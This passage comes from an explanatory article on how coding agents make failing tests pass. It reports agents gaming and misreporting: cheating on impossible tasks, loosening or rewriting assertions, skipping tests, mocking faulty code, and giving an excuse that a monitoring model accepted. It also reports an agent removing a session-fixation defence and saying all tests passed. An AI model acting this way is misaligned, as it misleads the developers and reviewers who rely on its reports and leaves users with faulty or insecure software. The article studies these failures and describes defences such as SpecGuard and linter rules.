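A project could have a second model read the record of the agent's actions and flag suspicious changes. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, using 2,371 transcripts of cheating on SWE-bench tasks and 193 on LiveCodeBench tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the LiveCodeBench cases. On SWE-bench, where changes span several files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

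Some agents gave reasons that the monitor accepted. One task required the agent to stop using the outdated names of two database settings in Django, a framework for web applications. The altered test expected the outdated name to take precedence if both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as "backward compatibility". The monitor, Claude Opus 4, agreed that the solution supported old and new names, but missed that it gave precedence to the wrong one. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. The difference matters little to a reviewer, because the explanation is equally plausible either way.

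### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in *ImpossibleBench*. Anthropic runs its own impossible coding tasks and publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives figures for that model and Claude Opus 4.6. The technology site All Things How reports the same figures for Opus 4.6 and adds figures for Opus 4.7.

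| Model | Cheating rate | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6 without the instruction not to cheat, but it responded far more strongly to that instruction. These numbers are not comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*. The tasks are different, and Zhong and colleagues note that an earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.1, did not disclose how Anthropic had built or scored its tasks. Anthropic (2025) also corrected the impossible-task figures it had first published for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The rates in the table don't separate edited tests from other ways of cheating.

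Biyani and Dvijotham give a headline figure of 81% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol on altered SWE-bench tasks, but they don't explain how they measured it. Vaid's results are better documented and much more encouraging. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But these were small LiveCodeBench problems, and GPT-5 also had a low rate on those, 2.9%, while passing 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench. The results for Luna and Opus 5.5 therefore don't establish how often a current model edits a test in a large project.

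### Tests that keep passing

If failures draw an agent's attention to tests, the agent will tend to overlook tests that need changing but don't fail. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied this with 314 commits from ten open-source Java projects in which developers had changed both the program and its tests. They kept the new program, restored the old tests, and asked agents to update them. They ran three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, in seven combinations with six models.

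The study sorted the developers' test changes into three groups. Breaking tests fail on the new program, stale tests still pass but no longer properly check the updated behaviour, and missing tests are ones the developers had to add. The table gives averages over the seven combinations. Precision is the share of an agent's changes that matched the developers', recall is the share of the developers' changes that the agent found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are.

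| Kind of test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 53% | 68% | 59.9% |
| Missing | 64% | 45% | 52.9% |
| Stale | 31% | 42% | 35.8% |

The seven combinations of agent and model had overall scores between 45.7% and 49.4%, so neither choice made much difference. A crude program that listed every test calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, more than any agent did, but fewer than 2% of the tests it listed were stale.

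A commit to jsoup, a library for reading HTML, shows how agents miss stale tests. The developers changed how the library indents its output, and three tests failed because their expected text had the old indentation. Another test, `unwrap`, removed all line breaks before comparing, so it passed with either layout. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all repaired the three failing tests, but none changed `unwrap`.

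According to the record of its run, Codex CLI looked at the change, ran one test class, and corrected the assertion that failed. Later it ran the whole suite and found two more failures in another package. It corrected those too, and stopped once every test passed and coverage was adequate. Shang and colleagues call this an "execute-fail-fix" loop. The loop works for breaking tests, but a weak test, including one that somebody loosened earlier, still passes, so the agent has no failure to fix.

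This experiment does not measure whether agents prefer to change the test or the code, because the prompt prohibited any change to the program. It also described the program as up to date and asked for tests that "reflect current source behavior". It was fair to assume that the code was correct, since experienced developers had already accepted the commits. But if one of the commits had introduced the sign error in the shop's discount, an agent that followed the instructions would have changed the test's expected value from 90 to 110. A developer who asks an agent to "update the tests after my change" gives it much the same instruction.

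Some newer results look better but depend on the same assumption. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), Claude Code and Gemini CLI updated tests successfully in about 74% of tasks. An update counts as successful if the tests pass on the new version of the program and fail on the old one. In the discount example, changing the expected value from 90 to 110 would meet that standard if the new version had the error.

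### When the test is wrong

Changing a failing test is often the right response. In 172 of the 314 commits that Shang and colleagues collected, developers updated tests that no longer compiled or passed. The researchers chose commits that included test changes, so the figure doesn't measure how common such updates are, but it shows that they are ordinary work. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of six Java programs by Pinto and colleagues (2012), in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

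Refusing to change a wrong test can also do damage. Biyani and Dvijotham describe a task whose description asked for a defence against session fixation, an attack in which the attacker gets a victim to log in under a session identifier the attacker already knows. The defence is a call that resets the identifier. Given an altered test that contradicted the description, the agent removed the call and reported that all tests passed. Editing the test instead would have broken a rule but left users safer, and reporting the contradiction would have been better still.

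Their tool, SpecGuard, looks for such contradictions before a coding agent starts work. It has three steps:

1. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a small program that states the intended behaviour. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.
2. The same model, in a separate run, translates the assertions in the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
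3. A third run connects the two, and Lean checks whether the intended behaviour fails any of the assertions.

SpecGuard can issue a certificate that no program f satisfies both Spec(f), the formalised description, and Test(f), the formalised tests. According to one Django issue, for example, a certain date format should print years with four digits, but the altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The Lean version of the description gives "0001", so no program can satisfy both.

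The certificate proves a contradiction between two translations, and either translation may be wrong. Someone experienced with Lean audited 60 certificates for Biyani and Dvijotham and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one of the flawed cases, the proof would have succeeded whatever result the test expected, because the connecting code never used the expected value. The test was wrong in that case, but the proof was not evidence of it.

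On 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol detected 57.0% of the contradictions and issued certificates for 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks and returned "inconclusive" for the other 34.9%. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect each project and give its opinion, taking the majority of five answers. This detected slightly more contradictions, 60.2%, but wrongly cleared the other 39.8%. An inconclusive result is useful because a person can then look at the task. If a project held back the inconclusive tasks as well, it would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but also hold back about 24% of the unaltered ones.

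The researchers also searched GitHub for wrong tests that had arisen naturally in 2026 and checked each candidate against the discussion and the eventual fix. They kept 22. SpecGuard recognised 9 as wrong, 8 of them with a certificate, accepted one as correct, and reached no conclusion on the other 12. The researchers found the cases by searching for phrases such as "incorrect test", so the count doesn't measure how common wrong tests are, but it does confirm that agents will encounter some.

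### What would justify the edit

To justify changing an expected value, an agent needs a source other than the program and the test, such as a requirement, the issue it is working on or a published standard. For this reason, SpecGuard does not show the tests to the model that writes the specification, and it treats the existing code as background that may be wrong.

An agent's opinion that a test is wrong is some evidence, but it needs checking. On unaltered SWE-bench tasks, the model that gave only its opinion reported a contradiction 2.3% of the time. If one test in a hundred is wrong, then among 1,000 tests the model would correctly flag about 6 of the 10 wrong ones and mistakenly flag about 23 of the 990 sound ones, so nearly four in five of its flags would be mistaken. SpecGuard has a false-alarm rate of 6.0%, so an even larger share of its flags would be mistaken. Wrong tests are presumably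 more common among failing tests than among tests in general, which would lower these shares, but such a verdict alone is not enough reason to let an agent rewrite assertions. A certificate is easier to check because a person can read the specification and see whether it describes the task.

The agent should also change the test only as far as the evidence supports. If the issue says that the shop has raised its standard discount from 10% to 15%, a test that expects a customer to pay 90 on a price of 100 is out of date. The agent should change the 90 to 85, which keeps the assertion as strict as before, and cite the issue in the pull request. The issue doesn't support replacing the assertion with "is not null", even though the old value was wrong. If nothing has changed except that the function returns 110, the agent should leave the test alone and look for the fault in the code, or report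 the disagreement if it can't tell whether the test or the code is right.

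## Assertions that accept too many outcomes

An agent can make a failing assertion pass by replacing the expected value, or by loosening the assertion so that the test accepts the faulty result as well as the correct one. The loosened test still accepts every outcome that the original test accepted.

If the original test accepted the correct result, the loosened test does too, so it passes on the corrected program. It passes on the faulty program only if the faulty result is in A′. The loosened test therefore either still reveals the fault or becomes weak, but it can't become fault-enforcing. It also passes wherever the original would have passed, so loosening is a low-risk way to make a failing suite pass.

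Agents also write loose assertions in new tests. For these tests, the "before" line in the examples below is the assertion the agent could have written instead. The examples are in JavaScript, where `expect(x).toBe(y)` asserts that x is y.

### Values, status codes and text

The simplest change replaces an exact value with a check that there is some value:

```js
expect(discounted(100, 10)).toBe(90);        // before
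expect(discounted(100, 10)).toBeDefined();   // after
```

Like the earlier "is not null" test, the new line accepts the faulty 110. It rejects only `undefined`, which JavaScript uses for a missing value. The related check `toBeTruthy` rejects values such as `null`, 0 and false, according to the *Assertions* page in the documentation for Playwright, a browser-testing framework, but it would still accept 110.

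In *The Problem With Your AI Tests*, Bromley gives the example of a test for a 10% discount on two items priced at 1,000 each. The test asserts that the total is at least zero, that the field recording the discount is truthy, and that a list of adjustments is defined. The correct total is 1,800, but the shop's sign error would add the discount instead of subtracting it, and the resulting total of 2,200 would pass all three checks. People write assertions like these too. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 files and found that agents and humans wrote strong and weak assertions in roughly the same proportions.

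Web servers answer each request with a three-digit status code. Codes from 200 to 299 mean success, codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean that the server itself failed. A test of a request that should succeed might change like this:

```js
expect(response.status()).toBe(200);                    // before
expect([200, 400, 500]).toContain(response.status());   // after
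```

The test now also accepts a rejected request (400) and a server failure (500), although 500 is never a successful response to a valid request. A shorter list, such as 200 and 201, can be reasonable because both codes mean success and a specification may allow either.

Command-line programs have a similar code, the exit code, which is normally 0 unless the program reports an error. A program that prints the wrong answer usually still exits with 0, so a test that checks only the exit code accepts almost any output. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used an agent to write tests for 200 existing programs. They ran a linter, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, to flag tests that checked only the exit code, looked for a very short piece of text, or accepted either of two results. The agent then revised the flagged tests, and the researchers discarded any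 test that also passed on a dummy program. This last step removes tests that accept anything, but it could leave in a test that accepts the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

Tests of numbers often need some tolerance, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In JavaScript, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A tolerance can also grow until it covers a real fault:

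```js
expect(Math.abs(total - 90)).toBeLessThan(0.005);   // before
expect(Math.abs(total - 90)).toBeLessThan(25);      // after
```

The first line accepts totals within half a cent of 90. The second accepts anything between 65 and 115, including the faulty 110. Rounding can't explain a difference of 20, so the wider tolerance has no justification except that it makes the test pass.

How much tolerance a numeric assertion should allow depends on what the number measures. Ceylan's *Test what the toast cannot prove* describes an event form in which changing the address could leave the old map coordinates in place. Ceylan's stronger test checks the saved latitude with `toBeCloseTo(48.2, 4)`, which allows an error of 0.00005 degrees, or about 5.5 metres. Changing the 4 to a 0 would allow half a degree, or about 55 kilometres, so the test would accept the old latitude after almost any move within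 a city.

Screenshot comparisons can also have a tolerance. Playwright's *LocatorAssertions* describes a setting for the share of pixels that may differ from a saved image. Many web applications report the result of an action in a toast, a message that appears briefly on the screen. A 300 by 60 pixel toast covers just under 2% of a 1280 by 720 screenshot, so a test with a 2% tolerance could pass even if an error toast appeared.

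Text assertions become loose when a pattern replaces the full message:

```js
await expect(toast).toHaveText('Profile saved');   // before
await expect(toast).toHaveText(/saved/i);          // after
```

`toHaveText` compares the whole text when given a string, ignoring differences in spacing. The second line contains a regular expression (a text pattern) that matches "saved" anywhere in the text, in any capitalisation. It accepts "Profile saved", but also "Profile could not be saved" and "Not saved: server error". `toContainText('saved')` has nearly the same effect.

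The same problem can arise in the locator, the expression that picks out an element on the page. By default, `getByText('saved')` finds any element whose text contains that word. A test that uses it to check that a success message is visible will also pass if the page shows an error message containing the word instead. Playwright's `exact` option requires the whole string to match. If part of a message varies, a regular expression can specify the rest, as in `/^Profile saved at \d\d:\d\d$/`, where `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text.

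An assertion can also ignore the order of events. In a test of the web crawler Crawl4AI, the developers compared the complete sequence of actions with an expected list. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) reports that an agent's test of the same behaviour checked only that two calls had both occurred, in either order. Ignoring the order is harmless when the actions are independent, but not when one must come first, such as logging in before opening a private page.

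### Branches and ignored exceptions

Bromley's example of a conditional test concerns a refund of 500. A strict test and his conditional version compare as follows:

```js
expect(result.refundedAmount).toBe(500);                      // before

if (result.success) expect(result.refundedAmount).toBe(500);  // after
else expect(result.errorCode).toBeDefined();
```

The conditional test still rejects a successful refund of the wrong amount, but it accepts every failed refund that comes with an error code. If the payment service refused all refunds, the test would pass on every run.

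The second branch checks only that the failure has a code. The test therefore passes on either a successful refund of 500 or a failed refund with any code. Each line may seem reasonable when read separately, but the test doesn't specify which branch should run.

An `if` without an `else` is looser still, because the test checks nothing when the condition is false. Biome's *noConditionalExpect (JavaScript)* documents a linter rule against conditional assertions and gives this silent pass as the reason. Checking that an assertion runs would not catch the problem in the refund test, because one of its assertions always runs. *ProgramGym* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that reproduce existing programs, has a separate rule for each pattern. One rejects an `if` that contains assertions and has no `else`, and the other rejects an if/else with assertions in both branches.

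Exceptions give an agent another way to accept a failure. An exception is an error that interrupts the program. A `try` block with an empty `catch` stops it before it reaches the test runner:

```js
await saveProfile(form);                            // before
try { await saveProfile(form); } catch (error) {}   // after
```

The new version accepts any exception that `saveProfile` raises, from a lost connection to a misspelled variable. Logging the error inside the `catch` block makes the code look more careful but doesn't change the result.

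Putting the assertion inside the `try` block makes matters worse. A failed assertion is an exception too, so the empty `catch` removes it as well:

```js
try {
  expect(discounted(100, 10)).toBe(90);
} catch (error) {}
```

This test passes whatever the function returns. It contains the right expected value, and a quick reader may see only that line.

Tests for expected errors can have a similar flaw. Oxc's documentation for another linter rule, *jest/no-conditional-expect*, shows a test that calls a function in a `try` block and asserts in the `catch` block that the error has the code `MODULE_NOT_FOUND`. If the function wrongly succeeds, the `catch` block never runs and the test passes. The page recommends `await expect(foo).rejects.toThrow(Error)`, which fails if no error occurs.

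The command that starts the tests can also hide failures. In a Unix shell, `pytest || true` runs a Python test suite and reports success even if the suite failed. The individual assertions remain as strict as before, but CI receives only the final success status. *ProgramGym* has a rule against launchers that hide failures this way.

### Regenerated reference files

Like the Catch2 test described earlier, some tests compare the program's output with a saved copy, often called a snapshot or golden file. When the output changes, the developer runs a command that overwrites the file. With the faulty discount, a saved receipt might change like this:

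```diff
- Total to pay: 90.00
+ Total to pay: 110.00
```

The test's code stays the same, but the test now accepts 110.00 instead of 90.00. This edit makes the test fault-enforcing, just as replacing 90 with 110 in an ordinary assertion would, though it doesn't strictly loosen the test. Regenerating a file is easier to do by accident, however, because one command can replace hundreds of lines without the agent considering any of them.

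A reference file does become a loose check if the test creates it from the output it is about to judge:

```js
expect(receipt).toBe(readFileSync('expected.txt', 'utf8'));   // before

writeFileSync('expected.txt', receipt);                       // after
expect(receipt).toBe(readFileSync('expected.txt', 'utf8'));
```

The second version compares the receipt with a copy made a moment earlier, so any receipt passes. *ProgramGym* rejects tests that mention golden data and also write to a file.

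Banik and colleagues put tests that check only a snapshot in their weak group. An ordinary snapshot test is among the strictest in how few outcomes it accepts, since a single changed character can make it fail. Its weakness is that the expected output usually comes from the program being tested, as with EvoSuite's recorded assertions.

### Tests that demand the error

An agent can also rewrite an assertion so that the test passes only if the fault occurs. Suppose that saving a profile raises an exception when the user's name contains an apostrophe, because the program builds its database command incorrectly. The name O'Brien should be valid. Here are three ways to test it:

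```js
await saveProfile({ name: "O'Brien" });
try { await saveProfile({ name: "O'Brien" }); } catch (error) {}
await expect(saveProfile({ name: "O'Brien" })).rejects.toThrow();
```

| Test | Faulty code (raises an exception) | Corrected code (saves the name) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the function | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| Ignores any exception | passes | passes | weak |
| Requires an exception | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |

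The second and third tests both wrongly pass while O'Brien can't save a profile, but they need different repairs. Removing the `try` and `catch` from the second test restores the original check. The third test asserts the opposite of the requirement, so the developer has to reverse the assertion.

The third assertion is wrong because of what the program is supposed to do with the input, not because of its form. If the shop doesn't allow empty names, a test should require an exception for an empty name, and the code would look almost identical.

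### A profile form that fails to save

Browser tests make it particularly easy to accept a failure, because a page may report success and failure in the same place. Consider a profile page with a field for the user's display name. The stored name is Sam, and an end-to-end test, one that drives the whole application as a user would, changes it to Samira:

```js
await page.goto('/profile');
await page.getByLabel('Display name').fill('Samira');
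await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Save' }).click();
```

The browser sends the new name to the server. Because of a bug, the server answers 500 and stores nothing. The page then shows a red toast that reads "Could not save profile". If the save had worked, a green toast would have read "Profile saved". Both toasts belong to the class `toast`, a label in the page's code, and each also has a class of its own:

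```js
const success = page.locator('.toast-success');
const failure = page.locator('.toast-error');
```

The agent now has to decide what the test should check after the click. Four possible endings are:

```js
// Test 1: any toast
await expect(page.locator('.toast')).toBeVisible();

// Test 2: a success toast or an error toast
await expect(success.or(failure)).toBeVisible();

// Test 3: a success toast
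await expect(success).toBeVisible();

// Test 4: a success toast, and the new name after reloading
await expect(success).toBeVisible();
await page.reload();
await expect(page.getByLabel('Display name')).toHaveValue('Samira');
```

The table adds a third situation, in which the page shows the success toast although the server has stored nothing.

| Test | Working save | Failed save, error toast | False success message, nothing stored |
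|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any toast | passes | passes | passes |
| 2. Success or error toast | passes | passes | passes |
| 3. Success toast | passes | fails | passes |
| 4. Success toast and new name after reload | passes | fails | fails |

Tests 1 and 2 pass in all three situations, so they don't show whether the user's profile was saved or lost. Test 1 also passes on unrelated messages, such as a warning that the session will soon expire. Both tests do fail if the Save button does nothing and no toast appears. A test that required the error toast would be fault-enforcing.

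Test 3 catches the server error as long as the page reports it correctly. A small programming mistake can produce a false success message. JavaScript's `fetch` function, which sends a request to a server, raises an exception if the connection fails but not if the server returns a 500 error. If a page calls `fetch` and doesn't check the status code, it can show the success toast even though the profile wasn't saved.

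A related fault in Ceylan's event form could save the wrong coordinates while showing users a success toast. The tests missed it because they mostly checked that a dialog had closed or a success screen had appeared. In *Why toast-only Playwright tests are not enough*, Ternovoy gives a checkout test that asserts only that a success toast is visible. He would keep that assertion and add checks on the order confirmation, the chosen plan and the final price. He built the example himself and offers a tool for reviewing such tests, so his post explains the problem but isn't evidence of how often it happens.

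Before the reload in test 4, the field contains "Samira" because the test typed it there, so checking the value then would not show whether the server had saved it. The test waits for the toast before reloading because an immediate reload could interrupt the save request. The new name also has to differ from the stored one. If an earlier run had saved "Samira" and nobody had reset the profile, the test would pass even if the latest save did nothing.

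*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports this last mistake in a test by GPT-5.4. The researchers check agents' tests by replacing the code under test with code that does nothing. In the document manager paperless-ngx, they replaced a function that processes emails with one that only returns 0. GPT-5.4 had tested the original function with messages that the program had already seen, and asserted that the result was 0, that the program had made no further calls, and that two messages remained. All three assertions checked for exact values, but they still passed when the function did nothing. The reference tests instead used cases where something had to change, such as deleting messages so that the number in the mailbox fell from three to one.

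Test 4 has limits too, because some pages keep a copy of unsaved text in the browser and restore it after a reload. The field could then show "Samira" although the server still has "Sam". Ceylan avoids this by requesting the saved record directly from the server and comparing its fields. This also lets a test check values that the page doesn't display, such as the coordinates in his event form.

### Either-or locators and soft assertions

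Test 2 uses `or()`, which matches elements that fit either of two locators. If both the success and the error toast appear, it matches two elements, and Playwright may stop with a "strict mode violation" because the assertion expects a single element. The documentation suggests adding `.first()`, which selects the first match. With that addition, test 2 passes even if the page shows "Profile saved" and "Could not save profile" at the same time.

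The documentation's example of `or()` shows how to use it without loosening the test. A user wants to write an email, but a security dialog sometimes appears first. The test waits until either the "New email" button or the dialog is visible, dismisses the dialog if there is one, and then clicks the button. If it can't click the button, the test fails, whether or not the dialog appeared. In the profile test, `or()` is the final check, so no later step distinguishes success from failure.

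Using a condition instead of `or()` can introduce a timing problem as well:

```js
if (await failure.isVisible()) {
  throw new Error('The profile was not saved');
}
```

The test is meant to fail if the error toast appears, but `isVisible()` returns immediately. Right after the click, the server has usually not replied yet, so there is no toast, the condition is false and the test passes. Asserting that the error toast is hidden, with `await expect(failure).toBeHidden()`, has the same weakness, because an element that isn't on the page counts as hidden. Waiting for the success toast avoids the problem.

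If an agent changes `expect(success)` to a soft assertion, `expect.soft(success)`, the test accepts exactly the same outcomes as before. A failed soft assertion lets the test continue instead of ending it at once, but Playwright still marks the test as failed.

A soft assertion can make a failure easier to diagnose. In test 4, a soft check of the success toast would let the test reload the page and check the name even if the toast is missing. If the toast is missing but the name is correct, the fault is probably in the toast or its timing. If both checks fail, the save probably didn't work.

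`expect(...).toPass()` repeats a block of code until it passes. If the block only reads the saved name, this gives a slow server time to finish saving. If it also includes the click on Save, the test resubmits the form on each attempt, so it passes even when the save fails twice and works the third time, though a user who clicked once would have lost the change.

### Why agents reach for the broad check

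Nobody appears to have measured why agents accept error toasts in particular, but the conditions in which they write browser tests suggest several reasons. One is that toasts are awkward to test. A toast may disappear after a few seconds, so a test that does something else first can miss it. It may also appear too late, since Playwright's web assertions time out after five seconds by default. A test that waits for any toast will accept whichever message is showing, so it may fail less often. A longer timeout on that one assertion would allow for a slow server without accepting a failed save.

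Unreliable test environments are another reason. The server that the agent starts for its tests may lack a database table, a password for an outside service or some sample data, so saving the profile may give a 500 every time, even if the program's code is correct. An agent that can't tell a bug from a missing setting may decide that the test should accept both a successful save and a 500. Bromley remarks that some conditional tests look as though the model had built "graceful error handling" into the test suite. Such handling hides failures in a test, though it is good practice in the application, where the user needs a helpful message when a save fails.

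The agent may also have seen only the error. Suppose it first writes test 3 and runs it. The test fails because no success toast appears, and the agent inspects the page and finds "Could not save profile". It now knows that this toast has the class `toast-error` and that a test looking for it would pass. Adding `.or(failure)` takes a few characters, whereas finding out why the server returned a 500 error means reading the server's log and perhaps repairing code that wasn't mentioned in the task.

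Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Playwright tests from plain-language descriptions, ran them and refined them until they passed. After each failed attempt, the model received the error messages, the failed assertions and the state of the page. The finished tests still failed in about 8% of runs for a short sequence of steps and about 48% for a longer one. The failures typically came after 70% to 80% of the steps, at a final interaction or assertion. Slack attributes them mainly to variation in the state of the page and to existing helper code that didn't fit.

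Slack's results support part of the explanation. They show that browser tests tend to break at the end, where the important check usually is, and that the agent sees the page's state when it retries. Slack did not report that the model loosened any assertions. The 48% failure rate shows that many of the finished tests could still fail, but not whether they failed for good reasons.

### When several outcomes are acceptable

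Some programs may correctly produce different results on different runs, and a test that accepts only one of them will fail on some correct runs. A test can accept several outcomes and still be sound, as long as each of them is correct.

Suppose two customers try to buy the last item in the shop at the same moment. Either may get it, depending on whose request arrives first, so a test shouldn't name the winner. It can still require that exactly one of them succeeds:

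```js
const results = await Promise.all([buy('Ana'), buy('Ben')]);
expect(results.filter(r => r.success)).toHaveLength(1);
```

This accepts a sale to Ana or to Ben. It rejects a sale to neither and a sale to both, which would mean the shop had sold an item it didn't have. Asserting that each request "succeeds or fails" would accept all four combinations.

Server responses often mix fixed and changing values. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a tool, NL2Test, that turns recorded requests into tests. The recorded responses include timestamps and request-tracing identifiers, so a test that compared every value would break for reasons unrelated to the business. NL2Test therefore uses a model to propose individual checks, each with a named field and an expected value, and validates them with ordinary code before writing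 the test. In the shop, the order number changes, so a test could check only its format while still requiring an exact total. Replacing the exact total with "is defined" as well would let wrong totals pass.

Where possible, it is better to remove the variation than to accept it, because the assertion can then be exact. A test can set the clock to a fixed time, give a random-number generator a fixed starting value, or sort a list whose order doesn't matter before comparing it. Ceylan's tests replace the outside map service with a fixed answer, so the expected coordinates are the same on every run.

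The error toast itself also deserves a test, since users need to know when a save has failed. The test should create the failure deliberately, and a separate test should cover the working save. Here `saveName` stands for the three lines that open the page, enter the name and click the button:

```js
test('shows an error when the server fails', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.route('**/api/profile/save',
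    route => route.fulfill({ status: 500 }));
  await saveName(page, 'Samira');
  await expect(page.locator('.toast-error'))
    .toHaveText('Could not save profile');
});

test('saves a new display name', async ({ page }) => {
  await saveName(page, 'Samira');
  await expect(page.locator('.toast-success'))
    .toHaveText('Profile saved');
  await page.reload();
  await expect(page.getByLabel('Display name')).toHaveValue('Samira');
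});
```

In the first test, `page.route` intercepts the request and returns a 500, so the error toast is the only correct result. The test doesn't depend on the server's bug, so it will still pass after someone fixes the bug. Without the `page.route` call, the same assertion would be fault-enforcing. The second test uses the real server, starts from a profile named Sam, and accepts only a successful save.

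If the test environment is broken, the second test will fail and the first will pass. The agent should then report that the server returned 500 and leave the assertion as it is, because the test correctly detected that the form does not save.

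## Skipped tests, replaced dependencies and expected-failure markers

An agent can also make a failing test suite pass without changing any assertion. The test still checks that the discounted price is 90, but either the runner skips that check or the test first replaces the faulty code with a stand-in.

The simplest way is to skip the test. With pytest, a test framework for Python, this takes one added line:

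```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="pricing under review")
def test_ten_percent_discount():
    assert discounted(100, 10) == 90
```

pytest no longer calls the function. It lists the test as skipped and reports success if nothing else fails. One line can also skip many tests. According to pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests that cannot succeed*, assigning a skip marker to the variable `pytestmark` at the top of a file skips every test in the file. Playwright's *Annotations* has a similar example for browser tests. A hook, which is code that runs before each test in a group, switches off all of them on mobile devices because the settings page doesn't work there yet.

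The instruction to skip a test may be outside the test files. Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two recent features that allow this. From version 1.62, released in July 2026, a reporter (a plug-in that normally formats the results) can mark tests as skipped before the run begins. From version 1.64, released in October, a setting can leave a whole browser out of the default run. Both features have ordinary uses, but someone who reviews only the changed tests would miss them.

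A test can also be skipped when something it needs is missing, such as a database, a package or the password for an outside service. The pytest guide gives an unavailable database as a common reason to skip, and pytest's `importorskip` function skips tests if Python can't import a given package.

An early return looks much like a conditional skip:

```python
def test_order_is_stored():
    db = connect()
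    if db is None:
        return
    db.save(Order(total=90))
    assert db.latest_order().total == 90
```

If a test returns early because there is no database, pytest counts it as passed, since the function ends without an error. If the test called `pytest.skip("no database")` instead of returning, pytest would at least report it as skipped.

The last method replaces the broken component with a mock, a stand-in that returns answers set in the test. The table shows what happens in each case.

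| Change to the test | What still runs | Reported as | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional skip | nothing | skipped | green |
| Conditional skip, dependency missing | only the check for the dependency | skipped | green |
| Early return, dependency missing | the lines before the return | passed | green |
| Mock of the broken component | the whole test, without the real component | passed | green |

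### A database that CI can't reach

Suppose the shop has 40 tests, and 12 of them need a database. They get their connection from a fixture, a function that prepares something for a test:

```python
@pytest.fixture
def db():
    try:
        return shop.connect()
    except ConnectionError:
        pytest.skip("database not available")
```

On the developer's laptop the database is running, so all 40 tests run. In CI nobody has started it. Each of the 12 tests asks for a connection, the fixture skips the test, and the run ends with this line:

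```text
28 passed, 12 skipped in 6.41s
```

pytest exits with code 0, and CI shows a green mark. It would do the same if all 40 tests had skipped in this way. The reason "database not available" doesn't appear, because pytest leaves out the details of skipped tests unless the developer asks for them with an option such as `-rs`.

CI ran 70% of the tests but skipped every test that checks whether the shop can store an order. If the pull request breaks order storage, CI will still show 28 passed and 12 skipped.

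The defect may even cause the skips. The fixture calls `shop.connect()`, which is part of the program under test. If an agent mistypes the database's port number while editing that function, the connection fails, the fixture's `except` clause treats the error as a missing database, and all 12 tests skip. Without that clause, the suite would fail.

Even the number of skips can mislead. If the 12 tests are in one file that begins with a call to `importorskip` and the package is missing, pytest skips the file before counting its tests. The summary then reads "28 passed, 1 skipped".

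None of this makes conditional skips wrong. A volunteer who wants to correct a spelling mistake shouldn't have to install a database first, and a test written for Windows has nothing to check on Linux. The skip is reasonable on a machine that doesn't need to have the database, but not in CI if the project relies on CI to test it. Many CI services set an environment variable named `CI`, which the fixture can use to tell the two apart:

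```python
    except ConnectionError:
        if os.environ.get("CI"):
            raise
        pytest.skip("no database on this machine")
```

The volunteer's run still skips the 12 tests, but the CI run now fails, with 28 passes and 12 errors. The mistyped port would also make CI fail.

### What a mock replaces

The effect of a mock depends on which component it replaces. In the shop, a function named `pay` charges a customer's card:

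```python
def pay(card, price, percent):
    card.charge(discounted(price, percent))

def test_pay_with_real_discount():
    card = Mock()
    pay(card, 100, 10)
    card.charge.assert_called_once_with(90)

def test_pay_with_mocked_discount():
    card = Mock()
    with patch("shop.discounted", return_value=90):
        pay(card, 100, 10)
    card.charge.assert_called_once_with(90)
```

`Mock()` creates an object that accepts any call and records it, so neither test charges a real card. The last line of each test checks that the program charged the card once, for 90.

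In the first test, `pay` uses the real discount function. The wrong sign in that function makes `pay` charge 110, so the test fails. In the second test, `patch` replaces the discount function with one that always returns 90, so the test passes whether the real function is faulty or correct. The second test is therefore weak, even though its assertion checks for the exact, correct amount.

Because both tests mock the card, they also don't check which unit the real card service expects for amounts. If it expects cents, a charge of 90 collects 90 cents from the customer. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, point out that mocks give assurance only as long as they match the real components, and that keeping them matched is hard while the real code changes.

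Browser tests allow the same replacement. Recall the profile form, where the server answers 500 and stores nothing. An agent could add this before the click on Save:

```js
await page.route('**/api/profile/save',
  route => route.fulfill({ status: 200 }));
```

The browser now receives a success code without contacting the server, so the page shows "Profile saved" and a test that looks for the success toast passes. Unlike the earlier test of the error toast, which used the same call with status 500, this test is supposed to check whether the server saves the name. Unless the agent also mocks the request that loads the profile, reloading the page would still expose the problem, because the server has the old name.

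### How often agents add mocks

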